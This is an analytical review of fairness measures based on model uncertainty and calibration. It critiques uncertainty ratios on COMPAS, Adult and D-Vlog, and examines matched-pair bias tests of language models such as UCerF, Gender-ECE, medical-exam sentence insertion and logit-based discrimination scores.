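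The Adult figures are hard to use. The epistemic ratio of 151 comes from dividing 0.0001 by 0.0000006, and both numbers are too small to affect any decision. The paper also gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.01 for Black people but a predictive uncertainty of only 0.0007, although predictive uncertainty should include aleatoric uncertainty.

The D-Vlog dataset provides the best support for the proposal because it has a known defect. Its creators cut every video at 596 seconds, which removed an average of 71 seconds from videos by women with depression. Kuzucu and colleagues suggest that this loss explains why the network was more uncertain about women when it used only sound. When the network used sound and video together, however, the uncertainty ratio did not reveal the effect of the cut, since uncertainty was the same for both sexes even though accuracy was 14 points lower for women.

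### When uncertainty differs and accuracy does not

The first premise is true, but synthetic set 1 supports it only with a badly calibrated model. With two classes, a prediction made with confidence c has a predictive uncertainty of 2c(1 − c). If a group's average uncertainty is U, then

$$1-U \;\le\; \text{mean confidence} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{1-2U}\right)$$

In set 1, the network's mean confidence for the high-uncertainty group was at most about 0.56. It classified about 95% of that group correctly, so it was underconfident by at least 39 percentage points. For the other group, mean confidence was between 0.89 and 0.94, close to the accuracy of 0.95. Calibrating the network for both groups would therefore remove most of the difference in uncertainty.

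Synthetic set 3 passes the test because of the opposite coincidence. The network was 93% accurate on one group, but its mean confidence for that group was at most 0.80, so it was underconfident by at least 13 points. If it had been calibrated for both groups, the difference in accuracy would have produced a difference in uncertainty.

The COMPAS network was overconfident about both races. For Black defendants, its mean confidence was between 0.77 and 0.87, but its accuracy was 0.70. For white defendants, its mean confidence was between 0.84 and 0.91, but its accuracy was 0.68. The ratio of 1.46 is therefore better evidence that the network understated its uncertainty about white defendants than that Black defendants were harder to predict. Overconfidence about white defendants probably helped them on the whole, because the network usually predicted that they would not reoffend.

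Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, report a similar pattern in content moderation, based on tests of 11 language models on hate-speech data labelled by people of different sexes and ethnicities. Some models predicted the labels of minority annotators accurately but with low confidence. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* also treats it as a fairness problem when a model is more certain of some correct answers than others.

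However, the measure that Urbinati and colleagues use depends on how often an annotator disagrees with the majority, as well as on the model's certainty. It is the difference between the model's Brier score against one annotator's label and its score against the majority label. With two possible labels, this difference is zero whenever the annotator agrees with the majority, however unsure the model is. Annotators who often disagree with the majority would therefore get different results from other annotators even if the model were equally confident about every message.

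### Two calibrated groups with unequal uncertainty

Calibration doesn't remove every difference in uncertainty, even between groups for which a model is equally accurate.

Suppose a lender's model is 70% accurate for both older and younger borrowers. Each prediction for an older borrower has a 0.3 chance of being wrong. The chance is 0.1 for half of the younger borrowers and 0.5 for the other half. The model's estimates of these chances are correct, so it is calibrated for both groups. The variance p(1 − p) is 0.21 for the older borrowers and averages 0.17 for the younger borrowers, the mean of 0.09 and 0.25. The ratio of the two variances is 1.24, so the model fails the test.

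The failure depends on which group's variance the lender divides by the other's. Dividing the younger borrowers' variance by the older borrowers' gives 0.81, which passes. Some calibrated models fail in either order. For example, if the chance of error were 0 for 40% of the younger borrowers and 0.5 for the other 60%, accuracy would still be 70%, but the ratio would be 1.40 in one order and 0.71 in the other.

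If a model is calibrated for two groups and has the same accuracy A for both, the larger uncertainty can be up to 2A times the smaller. At an accuracy of 0.95, the limit is 1.9, so a model calibrated for both groups could not produce the ratio of 4.67 for predictive uncertainty in synthetic set 1.

The result also depends on how the lender measures uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) defines uncertainty as the loss that a decision-maker should expect after choosing the best action according to the model's own probabilities. The appropriate measure then follows from the kind of loss that matters. Squared error leads to variance, and logarithmic loss leads to entropy. If the only concern is how many answers are wrong, the same definition leads to one minus the confidence. For the original pair of groups:

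| What the lender wants to minimize | Measure | Older borrowers | Younger borrowers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Variance | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.24 |
| Logarithmic loss | Entropy (bits) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1.20 |
| Wrong answers | One minus confidence | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The model fails when uncertainty is measured by variance, passes by a tiny margin when it is measured by entropy, and passes exactly when it is measured by confidence. Kuzucu and colleagues would need to explain why squared error is the relevant loss before a variance ratio of 1.24 could count against this lender.

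It is also unclear which group the model treats worse. Its predictions are more uncertain on average for older borrowers, but half of the younger borrowers get predictions no better than a coin toss. Kuzucu and colleagues acknowledge that a group average can hide such differences and suggest looking for better ways to summarize how uncertainty is distributed.

### Where lower certainty comes from

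The second premise is that unequal uncertainty reveals noise or missing data. To test it, we need to separate the reasons why a model might do worse on one group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's expected error into three parts. Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available features. Bias (B) is the extra error that arises when the model's typical prediction differs from the best one. Variance (V) here is the effect of predictions changing when developers train the model on a different sample. The gap in error between groups 0 and 1 is

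$$\bigl|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\bigr|$$

V can be negative for yes-or-no predictions because, when the model's typical prediction about someone is wrong, any change in the training data that flips the prediction corrects it.

More training examples reduce variance, and a more flexible model can reduce bias, but noise falls only if developers measure additional variables. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can be expected to have equal error rates unless it uses more information or departs from the best possible predictor. Suppose the lowest possible error rate is 10% for men and 20% for women. Without new information, a developer can equalize the error rates only by making the model less accurate for men.

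Their tests suggest that the main cause varies by task. For book ratings predicted from reviews, the mean squared error was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors, and they estimated that more samples from the less represented sex might remove the gap. For income predicted from the Adult data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false-negative rates between men and women by 40%. But they estimated that even unlimited data would leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false-negative rates and 8 in false-positive rates.

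Small groups did not always have the worst predictions. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they were only 3.4% of the patients and white patients were 71%. The gaps were also larger for some illnesses. Among cancer patients, error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Knowing this would help a hospital decide where to collect more data.

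### What the two kinds of uncertainty can't tell apart

Aleatoric uncertainty should correspond roughly to noise, and epistemic uncertainty to a lack of training data:

| Reason for low certainty | Example | Possible remedy | Expected kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy outcomes | Borrowers lose their jobs unexpectedly | None from existing information | Aleatoric |
| Less informative features | Credit files leave out rent payments | Measure more features | Aleatoric |
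| Less data | Few past borrowers from the group | Collect more examples | Epistemic |
| Too simple a model | One straight-line rule for everybody | Use a more flexible model | Depends on the definition |

Even a perfect estimate of aleatoric uncertainty could not distinguish the first two rows. If half of a group's borrowers repay and the model can't tell them apart from the rest, its best estimate of each borrower's chance of repaying is 0.5. This holds whether the cause is bad luck or a feature missing from the data, though the lender could fix only the second. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a new feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty while increasing epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more features needs more data.

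Researchers also disagree about the last row. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, explain that if a straight-line model is too simple for the data, the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric under some definitions because more data would not reduce it, but not under others because a better model would. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict too. For the loan applicant whose two draws gave 0 and 1, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement, but close to its minimum if defined as the number of models that still fit the data.

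Estimates from real networks are less reliable still. The synthetic data from Kuzucu and colleagues allow a direct check, because the formulas that generated the data determine how much error is unavoidable. The following figures treat two misprinted covariance matrices as symmetric:

| Synthetic set | Lowest possible error (two groups) | Estimated aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, 2% | 0.49, 0.11 |
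| 2 | 11%, under 0.1% | 0.19, 0.22 |
| 3 | 19%, 7% | 0.33, 0.32 |

In the first two sets, the estimated uncertainty is higher for the group with less noise. In the third, the estimates are almost equal even though one group has nearly three times as much unavoidable error. The likely cause in the first set is the scale of the data. The network had no hidden layers, so its logits grew in proportion to a point's distance from the class boundary. In the group with the higher estimate, the two classes lie on opposite sides of the boundary and are easy to separate, but all the points are close to it, so their logits are small.

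The Adult data show a similar mismatch. Chen and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method to estimate the unavoidable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. The estimates depend on assumptions about the data, but the two ranges don't overlap. Kuzucu and colleagues' network gave both sexes an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.01, which implies a mean confidence of about 0.99. Its accuracy was 73% for men and 87% for women, so the uncertainty ratio of 1.00 shows only that its confidence was very high for both.

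The two estimates also tend to rise and fall together. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), twelve methods used an entropy formula to split uncertainty on ImageNet into the two kinds, and the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for every method. The researchers estimated that the images could explain a correlation of at most 0.45, so most of the overlap came from the formulas. Kuzucu and colleagues split variance instead of entropy, but their two ratios also moved in the same direction in all three COMPAS comparisons. An auditor therefore couldn't use those ratios to decide whether to collect more cases or better features.

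### Whether more data would help

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the common view that higher epistemic uncertainty for a subgroup suggests that the training data under-represent it. The COMPAS results don't fit this view well, because epistemic uncertainty was higher for Black defendants even though the data contain more of them (3,175) than white defendants (2,103). Kuzucu and colleagues argue that the number of cases can mislead, and they attribute the higher uncertainty to an imbalance between outcomes. But about half of the Black defendants reoffended, so their outcomes were more balanced than those of white defendants.

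Some epistemic uncertainty remains no matter how many cases of the same kind researchers collect. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a construction that a drug trial can illustrate. Suppose a drug cures either every child or none, and in both cases has a 50% chance of curing each adult. A hospital with data only on adults could collect a million more adult cases and still learn nothing about whether the drug cures children, although treating one child would settle it. The uncertainty about children is entirely epistemic by the standard formula, but more data on adults can't reduce it. In a related construction, more data of the same kind increased the epistemic uncertainty.

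The distinction matters for lenders that learn about repayment only from the people they approve. If they rarely approve applicants from one district, more data on approved borrowers may barely reduce uncertainty about that district. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) notes that most research on uncertainty and fairness, including work by Kuzucu and colleagues, deals with static datasets, where this problem does not arise.

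Young also shows that disagreement between separately trained networks depends on how developers train them. Disagreement can fall to zero while epistemic uncertainty remains, or it can come only from the random weights the networks started with. Kuzucu and colleagues used five such networks for D-Vlog, so the epistemic ratio of 1.38 they report for sound is weak evidence that there is too little data on women.

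### Is unequal uncertainty unfair?

The third premise is more plausible. If a hospital keeps worse records for rural patients and its model therefore makes worse predictions about them, those patients have a legitimate complaint about the records and the predictions, but not about the model's lower certainty. A model that reported the same certainty for them as for other patients would give doctors less warning of the problem.

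Anthonio, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI*, draw the opposite conclusion from an uncertainty gap. They simulated patients whose imaging was missing 45% of the time at rural facilities and 10% of the time at large hospitals. Their model's uncertainty was 15.3% higher for the rural patients. They argue that a trustworthy system should show this gap, which they see as a sign that the health system serves rural patients badly.

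Their experiment is weak evidence that uncertainty identifies patients for whom a model is less reliable. The model was correct for 85.5% of rural patients and 82.6% of those at large hospitals, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also designed the model to become more uncertain whenever an image was missing, whether or not the image would have improved its prediction. So the gap in uncertainty shows that rural patients had more missing images, which the researchers had built into the simulation.

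Requiring equal uncertainty can also conflict with calibration. Suppose the best available model is 90% accurate for men and 75% accurate for women. If it is calibrated, its average predictive uncertainty is at most 0.18 for men and at least 0.25 for women, so the ratio of women's uncertainty to men's is at least 1.39. To pass the test, the developer must improve the predictions for women, worsen those for men, or misstate the model's confidence for at least one sex.

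The last option is the easiest, because setting a separate temperature for each group could equalize their average uncertainty without changing any predictions or improving any data. Kuzucu and colleagues note that developers could add their measure to the training loss, but they warn that forcing the estimates to match would not necessarily change the real uncertainties. Their measure is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than as a training target.

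Even when auditors use equal uncertainty only as a diagnostic, they need to check calibration first. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) distinguish uncertainty caused by noisy or incomplete credit histories from errors in uncertainty estimates caused by miscalibration for a particular group. They describe miscalibration as a modelling failure that developers can correct. If an uncertainty gap remains after recalibration, auditors can look for its cause in the data, including any decision to withhold information about one group.

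Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, propose instead that fair uncertainty estimates should be consistent when developers train the model in different ways and should match the randomness observed in the outcomes. Neither condition requires two groups to have equal uncertainty. The COMPAS network fails the second condition for both races, probably by more for white defendants, the group that Kuzucu and colleagues use as the benchmark in their ratio.

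## Confidence differences when only the group word changes

The COMPAS network was less certain about Black defendants than about white ones, but the two groups also had different records, and some defendants may have been harder to predict. A matched pair rules out this explanation because its two inputs are identical except for a word or sentence that marks group membership. For example, two loan applications might differ only in whether they say "Mr" or "Ms".

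In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) built matched sentences to test coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. In one example, a rule-based system linked a male or neutral pronoun to "the surgeon" but failed to link a female pronoun. All three systems they tested showed gender bias, which correlated with employment statistics for the occupations. Later researchers have used similar pairs to measure systems' confidence as well as their answers.

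### Why matched pairs are strong evidence

Suppose a bank runs 1,000 old loan files through a model twice, once with men's names and once with women's. The repayment records are the same both times, so the women's files can't be noisier or harder to predict than the men's. The confidence gap still equals the accuracy gap plus the difference in net overconfidence, but the change of names must cause both parts. Lower accuracy for women therefore can't excuse lower confidence about them, because the names would have caused the lower accuracy too.

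*Counterfactual fairness* requires that a prediction about a person not change with a protected attribute. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) adapts this requirement to chatbots, which can word equally good answers differently. It holds the task and context fixed, varies only the demographic expression, and requires every task-relevant behaviour to be equally likely in both versions. For a classifier, this means that each class must have the same probability in both versions. Equal confidence is a weaker requirement, which Lender B's model met while approving every man and rejecting every woman.

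Like any other confidence gap, a gap within matched pairs doesn't show which group's confidence is wrong. Treating the gap as bias also assumes that the group word can't affect the right answer. That assumption is safe when grammar settles the answer, but less safe in medicine. Suppose a patient's symptoms make one disease nine times as likely as another. If the second disease is three times as common in the patient's group, the odds fall to three to one. A well-calibrated doctor would keep the same diagnosis but lower their confidence from 90% to 75%.

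### Rare wording

Writers rarely call someone a "White physician" or a "cisgender nurse", so a phrase that names a group may disturb a model just because it is unusual. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models*, provide evidence on this. They took sentences from WinoBias, a set of coreference tests with two occupations in each sentence, and put one of 25 markers such as "White", "gay" or "poor" before an occupation. With male and female pronouns and three ways of placing the markers, this produced 245,700 prompts. They measured

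$$\text{coreference confidence} = P(\text{right occupation}) - P(\text{other occupation})$$

The disparity for each attribute, such as race, was the highest subgroup average minus the lowest. Across five language models, it reached 40% and exceeded 20% for seven of the ten attributes. The models' confidence was lowest for doubly disadvantaged people in roles that went against a stereotype, such as transgender women in mostly male occupations.

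But coreference confidence also fell when the marker was "White" or "cisgender". Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on memorized text instead of reasoning. Part of the fall for "Black" or "transgender" therefore probably comes from adding any unusual adjective. This makes comparing one marker with another more informative than comparing a marked sentence with an unmarked one, although "transgender" and "cisgender" may not be equally common in a model's training data.

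The formula for coreference confidence may contribute to the fall. Each prompt ends with the words "refers to the", and after a sentence about a young nurse, a model might continue with "young" instead of "nurse". That would lower the probability of "nurse" without indicating uncertainty about who is meant. Coreference confidence also mixes certainty with correctness. If a model gives the right occupation a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the result is 0.6. With the two reversed, it is −0.6, although the model's confidence in its answer is 0.8 both times.

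### Models that react to any edit

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) raise the broader objection that language models change their answers after almost any edit. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference was not significant, so the 14.9% figure alone would be poor evidence of sensitivity to gender.

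They then repeated an earlier study in which two Llama models made triage decisions about 100 patients. Of 120 tests, only five showed a larger effect than a paraphrase of the same size, and none of the five involved gender. The size of the paraphrase matters because a one-word change of gender could look harmless when compared with a heavily rewritten prompt. In one task, the smaller model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and 14% when it altered 60%.

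A paraphrase baseline can also hide a bias, because the share of changed answers doesn't show which way they changed. Suppose a paraphrase changes a lender's decision for 14 of 100 applicants, seven from yes to no and seven from no to yes, so the approval rate stays the same. If changing "Mr" to "Ms" also changes 14 decisions, but all from yes to no, the approval rate is 14 points lower with "Ms" than with "Mr".

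Yang and colleagues recommend a regression when researchers expect an effect in one direction. It estimates the change in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to a class. With two classes, the log-odds equal the difference between the logits. Yang and colleagues used this regression on biographies of professors and nurses. Rewriting a biography as a woman's lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B gave to "professor" by about 0.5, far more than chance could explain, but it changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

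A fall of 0.5 in log-odds lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.38. But the log-odds in this test had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, and at log-odds of 15, the same fall changes the probability only from 0.9999997 to 0.9999995. The model's logits clearly depend on gender, but its softmax confidence barely changes except when the classes are nearly tied. An auditor who looked only at average confidence could miss this bias.

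Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphrase test is conservative if a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning, because the group word must then have a larger effect than a real change in meaning. They therefore interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish the group word's effect from a paraphrase's, not as proof that the group word has no effect.

### UCerF, a score for certainty and correctness

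The measure from Kuzucu and colleagues compares only groups' uncertainty, so it can't distinguish a model that is confidently right about both groups from one that is confidently right about men and confidently wrong about women. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, propose a score called UCerF that does. For each sentence in a matched pair, they first convert the entropy H (in bits) over k possible answers into a certainty c between 0 and 1:

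$$c = \frac{k - 2^{H}}{k-1}$$

They then give the answer a desirability D, which is c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong. If the question has no right answer, D is c. The score for versions A and B of the sentence is

$$U = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|D_A - D_B|$$

Scores range from 0 (completely unfair) to 1 (perfectly fair). A test set's score is the average over its pairs.

In two of their examples, the model Falcon-40B has to decide whether a pronoun refers to a physician or a nurse. The probabilities below are rescaled so that the two occupations add up to 100%:

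| Sentence | Pronoun | Probability of the right occupation | Desirability | UCerF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A physician compliments a nurse on her or his thoroughness | her | 98% | 0.897 | 0.552 |
| | his | 51% | 0.000 | |
| A nurse hands a physician the records | him | 81% | 0.378 | 0.797 |
| | her | 42% | −0.028 | |

For the first sentence, the UCerF score is 1 − ½ × (0.897 − 0.000) = 0.552. The model picks the nurse with either pronoun, so its accuracy is the same for both. For the second sentence, the model picks the wrong person when the pronoun is "her", yet the UCerF score is higher (fairer).

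### What happens when a model samples its answers

Wang and colleagues defend this kind of result by pointing out that language models often sample their answers according to their probabilities instead of always giving the most probable one. If Falcon-40B sampled between the two occupations, it would pick the nurse 98% of the time for "her" but only 51% of the time for "his". The sentence with no accuracy gap would then have a gap of 47 points. Even at a temperature of 0.2, the model would be wrong about "his" 45% of the time. For the sentence about the records, the gap would be 40 points, so sampling supports UCerF's ranking of the two examples.

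This is a good argument for looking at probabilities, but it supports a simpler measure than UCerF. When a model samples at a temperature of 1, its expected accuracy is the probability it gives to the right answer. The gap in that probability is the balance gap described earlier, and researchers can calculate it for one-word answers without drawing any samples. UCerF can disagree with it because certainty changes very little near 50% and quickly near 100%. Take two invented models:

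| Probability of the right answer (he, she) | Most probable answer | Gap in sampled accuracy | UCerF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.90 | Right, right | 9 points | 0.84 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | Right, wrong | 20 points | 0.96 |

The second model has the larger accuracy gap whether it samples or always gives its most probable answer, but UCerF rates it as fairer.

### Why a hesitant model ranks first

Wang and colleagues considered WinoBias too small and repetitive for modern language models, so they built a larger set called SynthBias. GPT-4o wrote sentences with two occupations and one pronoun, and human annotators checked whether each sentence made sense and whom the pronoun could refer to. SynthBias has 31,756 sentences, about ten times as many as WinoBias. The pronoun's referent is clear in 17,624 of them and ambiguous in the other 14,132.

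They tested ten open models. Two results on the sentences with a clear answer show how much UCerF can differ from other measures. The equalized-odds gap below adds up the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates, so lower is fairer:

| Model | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | UCerF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 64.5% | 0.341 | 0.815 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.9% | 0.309 | 0.678 |

Pythia-1B had the lowest accuracy of the ten models but the best UCerF score. Mistral-7B was fifth in accuracy but had the worst UCerF score, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its high confidence in wrong, stereotyped answers.

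Pythia-1B's rank is due in large part to its low certainty. Two desirabilities can't differ by more than the sum of the two certainties, so a model's UCerF score can't be lower than 1 minus its mean certainty. Pythia-1B's mean certainty was 0.336, so it would have scored at least 0.664 even if its answers had depended entirely on the pronoun. In a multiple-choice version of WinoBias with three options, its accuracy was 33.9%, about the same as guessing, and its UCerF score was 0.999.

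Wang and colleagues recognize that fairness and performance are separate and suggest multiplying UCerF by accuracy. Among the eight models for which they report this product on SynthBias, Falcon-40B ranks first and Pythia-1B fifth.

They also found that small wording changes can affect the score. In a sentence where a CEO praises a baker, changing "amazing" pastries to "delicious" ones lowered the score from 0.918 to 0.792. This drop is almost as large as the difference between the best and worst of the ten models. Such effects should partly cancel over thousands of sentences, but a single pair is weak evidence about a model.

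### When a model switches its answer with the pronoun

UCerF has a more serious problem with ambiguous sentences. In one SynthBias example, a writer and a developer work on a project "before he submitted it", and nothing shows who submitted it. Suppose a model picks the developer for "he" and the writer for "she", each with a probability of 0.95. Its answer then depends only on the pronoun, which is the stereotyping the test is meant to detect.

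Because neither answer is right, the formula sets desirability equal to certainty. Certainty is 0.78 for both pronouns, so the score is 1 − ½ × |0.78 − 0.78| = 1, or perfectly fair. Any model that switches its answer with equal certainty also scores 1. The probability of "developer" would differ by 0.90 between the pronouns, so a score based on that probability would reflect the switch.

The published scores for ambiguous sentences don't fit this formula, however. On WinoBias, Mistral-7B's mean certainty was 0.825, so its score should be at least 0.825 when desirability equals certainty, but the reported score is 0.745. The researchers may have treated one of the two occupations as correct in calculating these scores, which would penalize a switch. Until this is clear, the rankings on ambiguous sentences are hard to interpret.

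### Gender-ECE and stereotypes as the right answer

In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) compare the probabilities a model assigns to a male and a female pronoun in the same sentence, rather than giving it the pronoun and asking for the occupation. They tested six open models on WinoBias and two similar datasets, including GenderLex, whose sentences end with the pronoun.

No pronoun is factually right in such a sentence, so a model's choice counts as correct if it matches the version that three people and an expert labelled as more stereotyped. "Accuracy" therefore measures agreement with human stereotypes. A model that always chose the stereotyped pronoun with a probability of 1 would have perfect accuracy and an ECE of zero.

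A new metric, Gender-ECE, averages two ECEs, one for the cases in which the model picks the male pronoun and one for the cases in which it picks the female pronoun. The average can hide a gap, since ECEs of 0.10 and 0.10 give the same result as 0 and 0.20, so readers need both values. For Gemma-2-9B on WinoBias, the ECE was 0.438 for male choices and 0.156 for female choices, so the model's confidence was less reliable when it picked the male pronoun.

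Sabir and colleagues also report that Gemma-2's ECE on WinoBias was 7% for male pronouns and 93% for female ones, which suggests the opposite. Their table, however, gives 0.067 and 0.895. These figures come from splitting the sentences by the human label instead of the model's choice, so they are not parts of Gender-ECE.

A model that always answers "male" with a confidence of 0.93 would produce exactly the 7% and 93% figures. It would always be correct on sentences labelled male, for a calibration error of 1 − 0.93 = 0.07, and never correct on sentences labelled female, for an error of 0.93. The GenderLex results fit the same explanation. Gemma-2 agreed with 61.7% of the labels there, and its overall ECE was 0.327. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 0.94. Always answering "male" at that confidence would give errors of about 6% and 94%, which match those the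 paper reports.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can have large calibration errors when researchers split the sentences by the right answer. Suppose annotators label 70% of sentences male, and a model gives "he" a probability of 0.7 in all of them. Its confidence matches its accuracy overall, but its error is 0.30 for the male sentences and 0.70 for the female ones. The figures of 7% and 93% therefore show that Gemma-2 is strongly biased toward male pronouns, not that its confidence is less reliable for women.

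Sabir and colleagues recalibrated the models with beta calibration, which can move predictions across the 0.5 threshold. This cut the ECE on WinoBias to about a third and raised the share of answers that agreed with the labels, from 61.1% to 76.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers warn that calibration does not remove bias, and by their labels it made the models' choices more stereotyped.

### One sentence added to a medical question

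Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, used a control that answers much of the objection about edits. They took 2,364 questions from US medical licensing exams and added one sentence, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual", just before the final question. The control version used "heterosexual" instead, so both versions interrupt the case description at the same point and in nearly the same words.

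They tested nine language models. Averaged over all nine, accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the heterosexual sentence and by 2.7 with the homosexual one, so nearly half of the fall would have happened with either sentence. The homosexual sentence had the worse effect in every model, but the difference in accuracy was statistically significant in only two, GPT-4.1-mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained for medicine. These are the changes from the original questions, in points, with GPT-5.1 for comparison:

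| Model | Accuracy, heterosexual | Accuracy, homosexual | Confidence, heterosexual | Confidence, homosexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 | −3.05 | +0.14 | −0.13 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | −2.65 | −7.21 | −1.99 | −5.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.80 | −1.35 | −0.81 | −1.27 |

When only the group word changed, GPT-4.1-mini made more mistakes but its confidence hardly changed, so a hospital that refers uncertain cases to a doctor would get almost no warning. OpenBioLLM-70B's mistakes increased much more, but its confidence also fell, so the hospital would get more warning. An auditor who looked only for a confidence gap would flag OpenBioLLM-70B and pass GPT-4.1-mini.

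We can't subtract these changes in confidence from the changes in accuracy, because Testoni and Calixto define confidence differently from the softmax measure. They asked each question ten times, calculated the entropy of the answers, divided it by its maximum for four options and subtracted the result from 1. Confidence is 1 when all ten answers match and 0.77, not 0.9, when nine of them do. OpenBioLLM-70B's fall of 5.49 points could therefore come from one answer in ten changing on about a quarter of the questions.

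The researchers repeated the test on four models, measuring confidence as the probability of the chosen option's letter, which is closer to softmax confidence. By this measure, OpenBioLLM-70B's confidence fell by only 2.38 points with the homosexual sentence, a third as much as its accuracy. A fall in confidence may therefore be a weaker warning sign than the entropy measure suggests. They don't report this check for GPT-4.1-mini.

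Testoni and Calixto describe the results as a calibration crisis, mainly because Brier scores got worse, but the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. With the homosexual sentence, OpenBioLLM-70B's Brier score rose by 32% and its ECE rose from 0.050 to 0.069. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by 6%, but its ECE stayed at 0.055. The evidence that the sentence harms accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it harms calibration.

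### How far the medical result depends on wording

The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. When the researchers put the information in the opening description of the patient, the homosexual version still reduced accuracy more than the heterosexual one in all four models tested this way. The difference between the two versions shrank from 4.6 points to 1.5 for OpenBioLLM-70B but hardly changed for GPT-4.1-mini, at 1.7 and 1.5. Replacing "homosexual" with "gay" made little difference to OpenBioLLM-70B, whose accuracy fell by 6.4 points instead of 7.2, but doubled the drop for one smaller medical model.

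Adding religion produced less regular results. OpenBioLLM-70B lost 7.2 points for a homosexual patient but only 2.7 for a homosexual Muslim patient. If the loss came only from the word "homosexual", adding a religion should not have removed most of it. In the smaller medical model, adding "Catholic" more than doubled the loss. Testoni and Calixto see these results as evidence of intersectional harm, but sensitivity to exact wording could explain some of them.

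Sexual orientation may also have some clinical relevance. The exam's answer key was written before the researchers added the sentence, and some conditions are more common among gay patients. Testoni and Calixto acknowledge that they could not separate such associations from bias. They excluded psychiatric questions from the main test because rates of mental disorders differ by sexual orientation. On 423 psychiatric questions, the two sentences had similar effects, although a modest difference could have gone undetected in this smaller sample.

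Not every change is clinically justified. In one open-ended question, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease. When a sentence described the patient as homosexual, it instead chose a kidney disease caused by HIV, which nothing else in the case supported, and its confidence stayed high. Across all the open-ended questions, its accuracy fell by 3.8 points with the homosexual sentence and 0.6 with the heterosexual one, a larger difference than in the multiple-choice test. A language model graded these answers and agreed with a clinician on 89% of those they both checked.

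### A discrimination score based on logits

Medical questions have an answer key, but many decisions about people do not. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, therefore measured only how a group word changed the probability of a favourable decision. They wrote 70 scenarios, such as a loan or a job offer, in which "yes" is always good for the applicant. Varying the applicant's age, gender and race produced 9,450 prompts for Claude 2.0, an early model from Anthropic. Their discrimination score is a difference in log-odds:

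$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{group})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{group})} - \ln\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{baseline})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{baseline})}$$

The baseline is a 60-year-old white man, and the researchers estimate the average over all scenarios with a regression. A positive score means that the model favours the group. The same score can mean very different changes in probability and confidence:

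| Baseline P(yes) | P(yes) with a score of +1 | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A shift in a group's favour lowers the model's confidence when it would otherwise answer no and raises it when it would otherwise answer yes. These changes can cancel out over a mixture of scenarios, so there could be a large discrimination score but no average confidence gap. Doubling the temperature halves the score.

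Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured older people. When names replaced explicit descriptions of race and gender, the effects for race and non-binary gender were smaller. Instructions such as a statement that discrimination is illegal removed much of the difference.

Yang and colleagues ran the same scenarios on two Llama models. The raw effects were similar, up to +1.00 for Black applicants on the larger model, but none of the 14 differences from the baseline person differed significantly from the effect of a paraphrase of the same size. This doesn't refute the finding about Claude 2.0, which is a different model. Tamkin and colleagues had checked that their results held when they rewrote the scenarios in other formats, but they did not compare the group words with a neutral paraphrase.

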